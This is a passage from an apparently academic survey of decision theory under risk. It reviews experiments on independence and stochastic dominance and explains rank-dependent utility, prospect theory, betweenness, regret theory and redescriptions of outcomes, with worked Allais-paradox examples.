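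Most of these experiments assume that people rank lotteries consistently and respect stochastic dominance. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested these assumptions together with independence in *Ever since Allais*. Their 168 participants, students at two Californian universities, each made 50 choices.

In each round, the participant divided a budget among three securities. One of three equally likely states would occur, and each security paid one token per unit in its own state and nothing in the others. Buying equal amounts of all three guaranteed a fixed payoff, while spending everything on the cheapest gave the highest average payoff but a two-thirds chance of nothing. Prices changed from round to round. The participant chose by clicking a point on a plane of affordable combinations in a three-dimensional diagram. Earlier experiments of this kind mostly used two securities and a budget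 line.

Dembo and colleagues then asked whether each person's 50 choices could fit three increasingly strict requirements.

1. *A consistent ranking.* Some continuous function that increases with the amount of each security gives the chosen combination the highest value in every round. This is impossible if, for example, someone chooses X when they could have had Y, and in another round chooses Y when X would have cost less.
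2. *Dominance as well.* Suppose there are only two securities, with equally likely states and prices of 1 and 2. Buying one unit of the first and two of the second costs 5. Buying two of the first and one of the second costs 4 and gives exactly the same lottery, and the money left over could buy more of both. So anyone who buys more of the dearer security violates dominance.
3. *Expected utility as well.* The value of a combination is the average of u(*x*₁), u(*x*₂) and u(*x*₃) for some increasing function *u* of the number of tokens. The test is nonparametric, which means that *u* can have any increasing, continuous shape, and need not be concave.

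Almost nobody makes 50 choices that fit a requirement perfectly, so each requirement gets a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the choices fit it. Researchers shrink every budget by the same proportion, only as far as needed for the choices to fit the requirement, and the score is the fraction of each budget that remains. A score of 0.9 means roughly that the person wasted up to 10% of the budget, judged by the best-fitting preference. A stricter requirement cannot raise the score.

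| Requirement | Participants scoring above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Consistent ranking | 63% |
| Consistent ranking and dominance | 28% |
| Expected utility | 16% |

The average score was 0.875 for the second requirement and 0.852 for the third. Participants therefore lost an average of 12.5% of the budget by departing from a consistent ranking that respects dominance, and only another 2.3% by departing from expected utility. The first loss was larger than the second for 85% of participants and at least twice as large for 74%, while 39% had no second loss.

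Dembo and colleagues recalculated the scores for 1,000 random halves of each person's data to check that a few odd choices had not caused these differences. The first loss was significantly larger for 84.5% of participants. In data from 956 people who chose between two securities, the figure was 89%.

A weak test could have produced this result, because shrinking budgets enough to allow for violations of dominance may also allow for violations of independence. Dembo and colleagues therefore simulated people who respected dominance about as well as the real participants did but otherwise chose at random. Among those with dominance scores above 0.95, the first loss was larger than the second for only 4% of the simulated people, compared with 65.5% of the real ones. But for scores between 0.8 and 0.85, the first loss was larger for all the real people and nearly all the simulated ones, so little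 can be learned from the comparison about the least consistent participants.

Theories that give up independence but keep a consistent ranking and dominance, as the best-known alternatives to expected utility do, can therefore recover at most the second, smaller loss, however well they describe the participants' attitudes to risk. Keaton Ellis, Shachar Kariv and Erkut Ozbay fitted specific theories to the same data and found that expected utility captured 85.1% of the predictable variation in people's choices, while the alternatives captured 85.2%. Giving up transitivity as well would not help much, because every participant who violated the first requirement made directly conflicting choices in at least one pair of rounds, and no complete ranking can explain such a conflict, even an intransitive one.

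The result does not show that people satisfy independence. The states were equally likely, so the experiment did not test choices like those in Allais's problem, where people weigh a 1% chance of nothing against a sure prize. In a smaller dataset with two unequally likely states, departures from consistency and dominance were only about as important as departures from independence. The larger loss may also come mostly from careless clicks, which no theory of preferences should try to explain. A small but deliberate violation of independence could matter more for a theory of rational choice than a large accidental violation of dominance.

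### Do people stand by their violations?

Savage decided on reflection that his Allais choices had been a mistake. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, describe two ways to test whether other people would judge their own choices the same way. Experimenters can give people arguments about their choices, or ask which general rules they want to follow and then point out where their choices broke those rules.

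Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used the first method in 1974. They gave each participant an argument against their answers, then asked the questions again. Violations of independence remained the most common response. But the study had only 29 participants, and the prizes were hypothetical.

Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. At first, 87 people satisfied independence and 60 violated it, with the violations split roughly equally between the Allais pattern and its reverse. Those who had violated independence then read an argument like Savage's, and the others read one like Allais's. Afterwards, 61 people violated independence, 50 in the Allais pattern and 11 in the reverse.

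Many people changed their answers even though the total stayed the same. Of the 60 people who read Savage's argument, 32 (53%) changed their answers to satisfy independence. Of the 87 who read Allais's argument, 31 (36%) switched to the Allais pattern and two to the reverse. Savage's argument persuaded a larger share of its readers, but more people read Allais's. By the end, the Allais pattern was more common than the reverse, which it had not been at the start. This is partly because nobody read an argument for the reverse pattern, and most of those who had shown it gave it up.

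Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck used the second method in 2022 and concluded that most violations are mistakes. They described several axioms in general terms and asked participants whether they wanted their choices to follow these axioms. For independence, 83% said yes, but three quarters of these people then violated it. When Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the conflict, 34% changed their choices to fit the axiom, 16% withdrew their support for it, and the remaining half did neither.

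The results of the two experiments are more alike than the conclusions drawn from them. In both, a substantial minority or a small majority of the people who had violated independence switched to satisfying it when they had a reason to reconsider. Humphrey and Kruse also gave people who had satisfied the axiom a reason to abandon it, and many did. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had endorsed an axiom and then broken it, so they could not observe whether people who had satisfied an axiom would abandon it. They also presented the standard axioms beside deliberately implausible ones, which may have made the standard ones look more attractive.

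Herweg and colleagues left out the implausible axioms and let everyone revise all their choices. They also displayed the lotteries so that participants could see what each option would have paid in the same state, which makes possible regret easy to notice. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up correcting it and endorsing the axiom, and as intentional if the person ended up keeping it and rejecting the axiom. Nearly 70% of the violations they could classify this way were intentional. About half of the participants fitted a clear category. Of these, 24% never violated an axiom, 24% did so only by mistake and 52% did so intentionally at least once.

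These percentages cover four axioms, and only one of them, branch independence, resembles the axiom that Allais attacked. Branch independence requires a preference between two options to stay the same when a payoff that both give with equal probability is replaced by another payoff in both. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for this axiom, for transitivity and for the requirement to treat equivalent lotteries alike, but not for stochastic dominance. Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries for which earlier experiments suggested that people might violate the axioms, for instance to avoid regret, so a smaller share of violations may be intentional in other choices.

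## Theories that replace independence

Someone who rejects independence after reflection still needs a way to rank lotteries, but completeness, transitivity and continuity alone allow almost any smooth ranking. Since the late 1970s, economists have proposed many theories that allow the Allais choices. These theories keep different parts of independence, so they rule out different choices.

### Weighting each probability separately

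Expected utility multiplies each utility by its probability. An obvious way to relax it is to transform the probabilities too, so that the value of a lottery is

w(*p*₁)u(*x*₁) + w(*p*₂)u(*x*₂) + … + w(*p*ₙ)u(*x*ₙ),

where w is an increasing function with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. Psychologists experimented with this formula from 1948 onwards. As Wakker (2025) explains in *The History of Prospect Theory for Risk and Its Future for Ambiguity*, they found it odd to describe someone's attitude to risk entirely by how much they enjoy extra money. Kahneman and Tversky's original prospect theory of 1979 also weights separate probabilities, with small ones counting for more than their share and large ones for less.

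Unless w(*p*) = *p*, this formula violates stochastic dominance. Suppose that w(*p*) = *p*² and that utility equals the amount of money. An 80% chance of 10 is worth 0.8² × 10 = 6.4. If we raise the prize to 11 in half of the winning cases, the lottery pays 10 with probability 0.4 and 11 with probability 0.4. The formula values this lottery at only 0.16 × 10 + 0.16 × 11 = 3.36, so the agent rejects the change even though it can only raise the payoff.

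*Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance* (Wakker, 1989) shows why weighting each prize's probability by any nonlinear function w violates stochastic dominance. For some probabilities *p* and *q*, w(*p* + *q*) differs from w(*p*) + w(*q*). Suppose w(*p* + *q*) is larger, and a lottery offers two prizes with probabilities *p* and *q*. Gradually lowering the better prize towards the other makes the lottery's value fall smoothly. Once the prizes are equal, they count as a single prize with probability *p* + *q*, and the value jumps up. If w(*p* + *q*) is smaller, raising the worse prize to match the better one makes the value drop.

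Overweighting small probabilities can produce absurd results when there are many prizes. Wakker (2023), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, considers a lottery with a 1% chance of nothing and a 1% chance of each of 99 different prizes between $1.00001 and $1.00099. With standard estimates of u and w, the lottery's certainty equivalent is $6.90, more than six times the largest prize.

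Kahneman and Tversky knew about the problem and assumed that people notice dominated options and discard them before weighing up the rest. But this repair creates cycles in preferences. The agent above prefers the 80% chance of 10 to a sure 5, and the sure 5 to the improved lottery, which is worth 3.36. If it also discards the 80% chance of 10 whenever the improved lottery is available, it prefers the improved lottery to the 80% chance of 10, which completes the cycle.

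### Rank-dependent utility

John Quiggin, an Australian student, found a better solution, which was to transform cumulative probabilities instead of the probabilities of separate outcomes. Jagdish Handa had published the separate-weighting formula in a leading economics journal in 1977, and Quiggin was one of ten readers who wrote in to point out that it violated dominance. Quiggin (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman has died*, recalls finding the solution in 1979 while working on an honours thesis.

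List the outcomes from worst to best as *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ, and let *P*ᵢ be the chance of getting at least *x*ᵢ. *Rank-dependent utility*, which Quiggin published in 1982, gives the lottery the value

V = u(*x*₁) + w(*P*₂)(u(*x*₂) − u(*x*₁)) + … + w(*P*ₙ)(u(*x*ₙ) − u(*x*ₙ₋₁)).

The agent is sure of getting at least the worst outcome, so the value of that outcome counts in full. Each step up to a better outcome counts in proportion to the transformed chance of reaching at least that level. A dominating lottery gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level, so its value cannot be lower. In the earlier example, the 80% chance of 10 is still worth 6.4, but the improved lottery is now worth 0.64 × 10 + 0.16 × 1 = 6.56.

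We can also write V as a weighted average of utilities, in which the weight of an outcome is w(chance of at least this outcome) − w(chance of something better). These weights add up to 1, but equally likely outcomes can have different weights. If w(*p*) = *p*² and there are three equally likely outcomes, the agent is pessimistic: the best outcome has a weight of 1/9, the middle one 3/9 and the worst 5/9. If w instead rises steeply near 0 and 1 and is flatter in between, the best and worst outcomes both get extra weight.

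Quiggin thought it reasonable to give equally likely outcomes different weights. Suppose a person's income next year is equally likely to be any amount, to the cent, within a $1,000 range, except for a 1 in 100,000 chance that they win a job paying $1 million. Each ordinary income is about as unlikely as the $1 million, but only the $1 million seems likely to get extra attention.

### The Allais choices with p squared

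Let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2, and let w(*p*) = *p*². Lottery B gives at least $1 million with probability 0.99 and $5 million with probability 0.10, so its value is 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901.

| Lottery | Expected utility | Rank-dependent utility |
|---|---|---|
| A: a sure $1 million | 1 | 1 |
| B: 10% $5 million, 89% $1 million, 1% nothing | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
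| C: 11% $1 million, 89% nothing | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| D: 10% $5 million, 90% nothing | 0.20 | 0.02 |

An expected-utility maximiser with these utilities takes the risky option both times. The rank-dependent agent chooses A and D. In both comparisons, the 10% chance of moving up from $1 million to $5 million adds 0.10² = 0.01 to the risky option's value. But lowering the chance of winning anything from 100% to 99% subtracts 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199, while lowering it from 11% to 10% subtracts only 0.0121 − 0.01 = 0.0021. The same pattern appears whenever the utility of $5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99.

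But the same function cannot explain the common ratio effect. With *p*², reducing the chance of winning from 100% to 80% multiplies the prize's weight by 0.64, and so does reducing it from 25% to 20%. An agent who prefers a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000 must therefore also prefer a 25% chance of 3,000 to a 20% chance of 4,000. Explaining both effects requires a function for which the first reduction lowers the weight by a larger proportion than the second. With the function that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the first reduction multiplies the weight by 0.61 and the second multiplies it by 0.90.

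### What remains of independence

Rank-dependent utility keeps independence for options under which the possible events rank in the same order. Two options are *comonotonic* if no event is better than another under one option and worse under the other. The *comonotonic sure-thing principle* restricts Savage's principle to such options. If two options have the same payoff on some event, replacing that payoff with another in both does not change which option is preferred, as long as all four options, the original two and the two that result, are comonotonic.

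In Savage's version with a hundred tickets, A and B both pay $1 million on tickets 12 to 100, which is more than B pays on ticket 1, where it pays nothing. C and D both pay nothing on tickets 12 to 100, which is less than the $1 million C pays on ticket 1. The ranking of the tickets has changed, so the theory allows a person to choose A over B but D over C. Now suppose that tickets 12 to 100 pay $5 million under both options, and that this is then raised to $6 million. These tickets are at least as good as every other ticket in both cases, so the theory does not allow the person's choice to change. If it did change, experimenters could refute the theory without knowing anything about the shapes of u and w.

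### Yaari's dual theory and CVaR

In *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (1987), Yaari explored what happens if we transform the probabilities but leave the money alone. The formula is rank-dependent utility with u(*x*) = *x*. For lotteries with no negative payoffs it becomes

V = ∫₀^∞ w(chance of more than *t*) d*t*.

All aversion to risk now comes from w. Yaari replaced independence for mixtures of probabilities with independence for mixtures of payments. Mixing the payments of two lotteries means lining them up so that their best results occur together and their worst results do too, then averaging the amounts. An agent that prefers A to B must also prefer A mixed with C in this way to B mixed with C in the same proportion.

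The alignment matters because two payments can be worth more together than separately if one can be high when the other is low. Suppose w(*p*) = *p*² and a bet pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. One bet is worth 0.5² × 100 = $25, and two bets on the same toss are worth $50. But two bets on separate tosses pay at least $100 with probability ¾ and $200 with probability ¼, so together they are worth 0.5625 × 100 + 0.0625 × 100 = $62.50.

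In Yaari's theory, choices don't depend on wealth or scale, so adding $1,000 to every payoff, or multiplying every payoff by ten, never changes which of two lotteries the agent prefers. An investor choosing between a safe asset and a single risky one would generally put everything into one of them, because the portfolio's value is linear in the share invested in the risky asset. Real investors often divide their money, so linear utility seems too restrictive as a general description. The theory can still produce the Allais choices, but *p*² is not pessimistic enough when $5 million is five times as good as $1 million, because B would be worth 1.0201 and A only 1. With *p*³, A is worth 1 and B 0.974, while D is worth 0.005 and C 0.0013, so the agent chooses A and D.

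CVaR is a special case of Yaari's theory. To average the worst share α of results, set w(*p*) to 0 for probabilities up to 1 − α, and let it rise in a straight line to 1 from there:

w(*p*) = max(0, (*p* − 1 + α)/α).

With α = ½, a 75% chance of 10 has a weight of 0.5 and a value of 5, as in the earlier calculation. Because w is zero for low probabilities, improvements to results outside the worst share do not raise the value. A quantile is a more extreme case, in which w jumps from 0 to 1 at a single probability.

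### Cumulative prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman adopted Quiggin's repair in 1992 and called the result *cumulative prospect theory*. It differs from rank-dependent utility in treating outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, often the person's current position. For gains, w⁺ transforms the chance of doing at least this well. For losses, w⁻ transforms the chance of doing at least this badly. If a bet gains *x* with probability *p* and otherwise loses *y*, its value is

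w⁺(*p*)v(*x*) + w⁻(1 − *p*)v(−*y*).

The two weights need not add up to 1. Wakker recalls writing down this formula before 1992 and discarding it because he wrongly thought that such weights must violate dominance.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated v(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for gains and v(−*y*) = −2.25*y*^0.88 for losses. Someone with these preferences values a 1% chance of winning $1,000 at about $37, but a 99% chance at only about $900. They would buy lottery tickets and also give up a good deal to remove a small risk from a nearly certain gain. For losses the pattern reverses, which fits the preference for gambling over accepting a sure loss. The kink at zero also explains caution over small bets. This person would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome were a gain of at least about $274.

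These patterns may not all be about risk. In 2024 Oprea reported similar behaviour when people valued "deterministic mirrors", which are described like lotteries but involve no risk. Critics restricted the sample and found that the effect disappeared for the median participant. Oprea replied that it remained in the average for the same people, whose responses were clearly skewed in the direction of prospect theory. If the effect is real, some of what economists call probability weighting comes from the difficulty of valuing complicated options. Such weights could still predict choices, but they would be a poor guide to how much risk a person wants to take.

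### Buchak's normative version

Prospect theory describes what people do. Buchak (2012), in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, uses almost the same mathematics for a claim about what rational people may do. In her *risk-weighted expected utility*, an option that gives the better of two outcomes with probability *p* has the value

u(worse) + r(*p*)(u(better) − u(worse)),

and options with more outcomes follow the rank-dependent formula. The probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief, and the risk function r expresses how much the agent cares about a chance of doing better compared with a guarantee. If r(*p*) = *p*, the theory reduces to expected utility, while, as *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) notes, r(*p*) = √*p* makes the agent risk-seeking.

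Buchak objects that an expected utility maximizer cannot care about "global" properties of a gamble, such as its minimum. Two people may agree about how good and how likely each outcome is, yet disagree about whether a better average makes up for a worse minimum. Expected utility can represent this only as a disagreement about how good the outcomes are. Buchak treats it as a disagreement about how to pursue the same ends, on which rational people may differ to some extent. This makes Allais's appeal to prudence more precise, and the calculation with *p*² shows that a consistent rule can support it.

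Someone convinced by the argument that only one branch of a lottery ever happens will not accept this freedom. They can ask why a guarantee should matter beyond the value of the outcomes it guarantees. Experiments cannot settle that disagreement, and whether Buchak's agents can act sensibly over time needs a separate argument. Her formula is only one way to let global properties count. In it, the weight of an outcome depends on its own probability and the probability of something strictly better. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) starts from this fact and develops more general rules.

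Buchak's theory does not allow Ellsberg's choices, because no single probability of drawing black fits both of them, whatever the risk function. David Schmeidler's theory, *Choquet expected utility*, allows them by attaching weights directly to events. Red could have a weight of 1/3, black 0, "red or yellow" 1/3 and "black or yellow" 2/3. The agent in Laeven and Stadje (2023) instead calculates a rank-dependent value under each of many possible probability models, adds a penalty that is larger for less plausible models, and judges the option by the lowest total.

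### Testing whether rank matters

Most estimates of probability weighting come from lotteries with only two outcomes, which provide little evidence on whether an outcome's rank affects its weight. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020) tested this with three outcomes in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*. Suppose a lottery pays X with probability 0.4, $24 with probability 0.3 and $18 with probability 0.3. If the $24 rises by $5, *k* is the amount the $18 would have to fall for the participant to be indifferent between the old and new lotteries. It measures the weight of the $24 prize relative to the $18 prize.

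Under expected utility, *k* does not depend on X. Under rank-dependent utility, *k* should change suddenly when X passes $24. If X is $21, $24 is the best prize, and its weight is w(0.3). If X is $32, $24 is the middle prize, and its weight is w(0.7) − w(0.4). With a weighting function that Bernheim and Sprenger fitted to simpler lotteries, the weight on $24 falls from about 0.33 to 0.21. The $18 prize is the worst in both cases, so its weight does not change.

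Participants' answers barely changed. The average *k* was $4.32 when X was in the middle and $4.34 when it was at the top. Across three sets of probabilities, the changes ranged from −3% to +3%, while standard estimates predicted falls of 22% to 46%. When Bernheim and Sprenger changed the probabilities and left the ranks alone, the answers implied a clearly curved w, which counts against explaining the small changes by a nearly straight one.

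Bernheim and Sprenger also tested what happens when one prize in a lottery is split into two nearly equal prizes. The split lowered the lottery's value, whereas separate weighting predicted an increase and rank dependence predicted almost no change. They suggest that people weight probabilities separately but dislike lotteries with many outcomes.

Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment*, replied that the experiment had measured rules of thumb instead of preferences. Participants may have crossed out X because both options contain it, and they had little reason to think hard about differences of about $5. Wakker adds that a 2007 experiment with larger differences mostly supported rank dependence, although it also found weights that changed when ranks did not.

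Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, ran seven new versions with 697 participants in total. They trained people to understand the probabilities, reduced the number of decisions and added questions in which the options had no payoff in common. On average, moving X from the middle to the top changed *k* by about 1%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points.

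Wakker (2024), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger (2023)*, objects that Bernheim and colleagues often raised the prizes but kept the difference at $5. They did this in three of the five versions with larger prizes. Only one version combined real payments with a larger difference, of $20. In that version *k* changed by about 15%, with a standard error of 7 percentage points. But *k* rose when X moved to the top, whereas the usual weighting function predicts a fall. So this result is weak evidence that rank matters, and it doesn't support prospect theory's account of how rank matters. In the version with an $80 difference and hypothetical payments, *k* hardly changed.

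The objection about confusion and low stakes is also incomplete, because tired or careless participants should have been just as insensitive to the changes in probability. Wakker defends cumulative prospect theory as the best available description, though not an exact one, and his own bibliography lists 59 violations of prospect theory. He has a strong case against going back to separate weighting, since a dislike of many outcomes does not stop the formula from violating dominance. Rank dependence is still a coherent theory, but the evidence so far casts serious doubt on its central assumption about people.

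### Betweenness and disappointment

Another family of theories keeps straight indifference lines. Its central axiom is *betweenness*: if the agent prefers A to B, it ranks any mixture of the two strictly between them, and if it is indifferent between A and B, it is indifferent between them and all their mixtures. Betweenness is the part of independence that involves no third lottery.

Rank-dependent utility usually violates betweenness. The agent that weights probabilities by *p*² and has utilities 0, 1 and 2 finds a sure $1 million as good as a 70.7% chance of $5 million, since 2 × 0.707² ≈ 1. But a coin toss between the two has a value of only 0.854, compared with 1 for either option. The agent would pay to avoid tossing a coin between options it considers equally good, which betweenness forbids.

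Soo Hong Chew's *weighted utility* (1983) gives each outcome a weight g(*x*) as well as a utility:

V = Σ *p*ᵢg(*x*ᵢ)u(*x*ᵢ) / Σ *p*ᵢg(*x*ᵢ).

Lotteries with value *v* satisfy Σ *p*ᵢg(*x*ᵢ)(u(*x*ᵢ) − *v*) = 0. This equation is linear in the probabilities, so the indifference lines are straight, but their slopes depend on *v*. The earlier agent's score, (*p*₃ + 2)/(*p*₁ + 0.1), has this form. Its utilities for nothing, $1 million and $5 million are about 1.8, 20 and 30, and winning nothing has eleven times the weight of either prize.

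Eddie Dekel's more general version (1986) replaces g(*x*)(u(*x*) − *v*) with a function φ(*x*, *v*) that rises with *x* and falls with *v*. The value of a lottery is the *v* for which Σ *p*ᵢφ(*x*ᵢ, *v*) = 0. In effect, the agent has a separate utility function for each indifference line.

Faruk Gul's *disappointment aversion* (1991) uses this freedom sparingly, adding only one number, β, to expected utility. An outcome disappoints if it is worse than the lottery's certainty equivalent, and disappointments count 1 + β times as much as other departures from it:

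V = Σ *p*ᵢu(*x*ᵢ) − β Σ *p*ᵢ max(V − u(*x*ᵢ), 0).

V appears on both sides because whether an outcome disappoints depends on the lottery's value. Gul keeps independence for mixtures that do not change which outcomes disappoint. If β is positive, the agent especially dislikes giving up certainty, because a sure thing cannot disappoint.

With utilities of 0, 1 and 1.15 and β = 1, B has an expected utility of 0.89 + 0.115 = 1.005. Only winning nothing disappoints, so V = 1.005 − 0.01V, which gives 0.995. The agent therefore prefers A, which is worth 1. It also prefers D to C, by 0.0605 to 0.0582. But with β = 1, the Allais pattern appears only when the utility of $5 million is between about 1.11 and 1.20. If that utility were 2, disappointments would have to count more than ten times as much as other departures for the agent to choose A. Gul's theory can therefore explain the Allais choices,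 but less easily than rank-dependent utility does.

Wakker considers betweenness empirically problematic and Gul's formula impractical because it defines V only implicitly. However, *Prospect Theory in Betweenness Form for Binary Lotteries* (2025) reports that a betweenness model fits the data from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 article even better than prospect theory does. The 1992 evidence for probability weighting comes from lotteries with only two outcomes, so this result mainly shows that such data are not enough to distinguish the two families of theories.

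### Machina's local utility functions

In 1982 Machina took a different approach and asked how much of expected utility survives if preferences are merely smooth. A smooth curve looks straight if we magnify a small enough piece of it. In the same way, a smooth ranking of lotteries looks like expected utility if we compare only lotteries close to a given one. Each lottery F therefore has its own *local utility function* U(*x*; F), and for a nearby lottery G,

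V(G) − V(F) ≈ Σ (*g*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ)U(*x*ᵢ; F),

where *g*ᵢ and *f*ᵢ are the probabilities of outcome *i*.

For example, if we set the local utility of $1 million to 0 for the agent with the score (*p*₃ + 2)/(*p*₁ + 0.1), then near lottery A the local utility of $5 million is 10 and that of nothing is −200. Switching from A to B moves 10% of the probability to $5 million and 1% to nothing, so the estimated change in score is 0.10 × 10 − 0.01 × 200 = −1. The true change is −0.91. Near C the local utilities are 1.01 and −2.04, so the estimated change for the switch from C to D is 0.081, and the true change is 0.080. The agent therefore makes the Allais choices while behaving much like an expected-utility maximiser in each, but its local utility function is far more cautious near A than near C.

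Many results about expected utility still hold when preferences are smooth. If every local utility function increases with money, the agent respects stochastic dominance, and if every one is concave, the agent is averse to risk everywhere. Smoothness alone rules out very little, so Machina added the hypothesis that local utility functions are more risk-averse near better lotteries. This hypothesis implies fanning out, so experiments that find the reverse Allais pattern count against it.

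If wealth is certain and the local utility function has no kinks, smooth preferences also explain caution over very small bets no better than expected utility does. By contrast, a rank-dependent agent with weighting function *p*² and linear utility accepts a 50–50 bet only if the possible gain is at least three times the possible loss, even when the stakes are a few cents.

### Cautious expected utility

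Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, David Dillenberger and Pietro Ortoleva proposed *cautious expected utility* in 2015 for an agent who is unsure which utility function to use. The agent calculates a lottery's certainty equivalent under every function in a set and takes the lowest:

V = min over *u* of *u*⁻¹(E[*u*(*x*)]).

Suppose one utility function is the square root of the amount in millions. The other equals the amount in millions up to $1 million, then rises to only 1.05 at $5 million. The table gives each lottery's certainty equivalent under each function.

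| Lottery | Under the square root | Under the other function | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| B | $1,240,000 | $995,000 | $995,000 |
| C | $12,100 | $110,000 | $12,100 |
| D | $50,000 | $105,000 | $50,000 |

The agent makes the Allais choices, although neither function alone would produce them. A sure amount has the same certainty equivalent under every function, so doubt about which function is right never lowers its value.

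Under *negative certainty independence*, the axiom that replaces independence, an agent that likes a gamble at least as much as a sure amount must still do so after both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Mixing may reverse a choice of the sure amount, but never a strict choice of the gamble. Gul's theory with a positive β also satisfies this axiom, and can be rewritten as cautious expected utility with a set of utility functions that each have a kink at a different amount.

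Jain and Nielsen's experiments provide fairly direct evidence against this axiom, because mixing reversed many choices of the gamble. Random errors may explain some of these reversals. If errors do not explain most of them, the theory cannot fit the results, however large its set of utility functions.

### Regret theory

David Bell, and Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, proposed *regret theory* in 1982. It gives up the assumption that each option has a value of its own. The agent compares two options state by state, and chooses *f* over *g* if

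Σ *p*ₛQ(u(*f*ₛ) − u(*g*ₛ)) > 0,

where *p*ₛ is the probability of state *s*, and *f*ₛ and *g*ₛ are what the options give in that state. The function Q has Q(−*d*) = −Q(*d*), and large differences count for more than their share. This captures the idea that missing out on something much better causes disproportionate regret. If Q(*d*) = *d*, we are back to expected utility.

Suppose a roll of a fair die determines which of three equally likely states occurs, the numbers in the table are utilities, and Q(*d*) is *d*² for positive *d* and −*d*² for negative *d*.

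| Option | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| *g* | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| *h* | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Option *f* is worse than *g* by 1 in two states and better by 2 in the third. Since −1 − 1 + 4 = 2 is positive, the agent prefers *f* to *g*. The same calculation shows that it prefers *g* to *h* and *h* to *f*, so its preferences form a cycle. All three options are the same lottery, with equal chances of 1, 2 and 3. So if we improve *g* very slightly in every state, it stochastically dominates *f*, but the agent still prefers *f*.

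Regret theory keeps the sure-thing principle, because a state where two options give the same result has a difference of zero and drops out of the comparison. The theory therefore rules out the Allais choices when the prizes follow Savage's arrangement of tickets, but allows them when separate draws decide what C and D pay. Suppose the utilities are 0, 1 and 1.2, with the same Q. The agent chooses A over B, because 0.01 × 1² is greater than 0.10 × 0.2². On Savage's tickets it must also choose C over D. With separate draws, there is a 0.089 probability that D wins and C does not, which would cause an agent that chose C a good deal of regret. The total for C against D is then 0.099 × 1² − 0.089 × 1.2² − 0.011 × 0.2² ≈ −0.03, so the agent chooses D.

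*Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests that Allais and Savage could have argued about transitivity, or about whether only the probabilities of outcomes should matter, rather than about independence. Regret is a reasonable explanation when people can see what each option would have paid in the same state, and many participants in Herweg and colleagues' experiment deliberately kept intransitive choices under such conditions. Regret cannot explain why people make the Allais choices when they can see which tickets pay the same under both options. Anyone who deliberately makes those choices then has to reject the sure-thing principle or count something besides money as part of the outcome.

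## Saving expected utility by describing outcomes more finely

Someone who makes the Allais choices can deny having violated any axiom. Choosing A over B and D over C contradicts expected utility only if winning nothing has the same utility in every gamble. Winning nothing may be worse after choosing B, which meant turning down a sure million, than after choosing D, because the person would probably have won nothing with C as well.

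### Two kinds of nothing

Let u(0\*) be the utility of winning nothing after turning down a sure million, and u(0) the utility of winning nothing otherwise. Choosing A over B now requires

u(0\*) < 11u(1) − 10u(5),

and choosing D over C requires

11u(1) − 10u(5) < u(0).

These conflict only if u(0\*) and u(0) are equal. Suppose u(0) = 0, u(1) = 1 and u(5) = 1.2. Then any u(0\*) below −1 is consistent with both choices. If it is −2, the expected utilities are 1 for A and 0.99 for B, and 0.12 for D and 0.11 for C. If u(5) were 2, u(0\*) would have to be below −9, so throwing away the million would have to lower utility by more than nine times as much as winning it raises utility.

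Howard Raiffa described this reply in 1968 but complained that "no longer is zero the same as zero". Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, think it rescues Savage's sure-thing principle too easily. Once the two kinds of nothing differ, B and D no longer have the same outcome on ticket 1, so the principle no longer connects the two choices. Baccelli and Mongin would prefer a redescription under which the principle implies that someone who chooses A must choose D.

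They also object that the redescription is incomplete. If regret counts on ticket 1, it should also count on tickets 2 to 11, where someone who chose A misses out on five million. Someone who chose D misses out on a million on ticket 1, just as someone who chose B does. Regret calculated ticket by ticket is therefore the same in both questions and cannot explain the switch.

Disappointment explains the Allais choices better, because it depends on how a result compares with what the same lottery could have paid on other tickets. B pays $1.39 million on average and D pays $500,000, so winning nothing falls further below the average with B. David Bell's 1985 theory subtracts a penalty for this shortfall and can produce the Allais choices. But it violates the sure-thing principle for amounts of money, so Baccelli and Mongin conclude that neither feeling can both explain the choices and save the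 principle.

A defender of expected utility can reply that the principle was never meant to hold for money alone. Bell's agent maximises expected utility if each outcome includes both the amount won and the lottery's average payoff. This claim has content because the agent must still satisfy independence for money when all the lotteries have the same average payoff.

### When any difference can split an outcome

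The danger is that outcomes can be split without limit. Suppose we describe every outcome as a prize together with the option that produced it, so that a million from A and a million from C are different outcomes. Each outcome then belongs to only one option. If numbers can represent a ranking of the options, we can use each option's number as the utility of every outcome it might produce. The option's expected utility then equals its number, whatever the probabilities are. Even someone who prefers a 1% chance of a million to a sure million maximises expected utility under this description.

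*Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) sets out this problem and adds that an observer could no longer predict one choice from another, because learning how someone ranks two options would reveal nothing about how they value the outcomes of a third.

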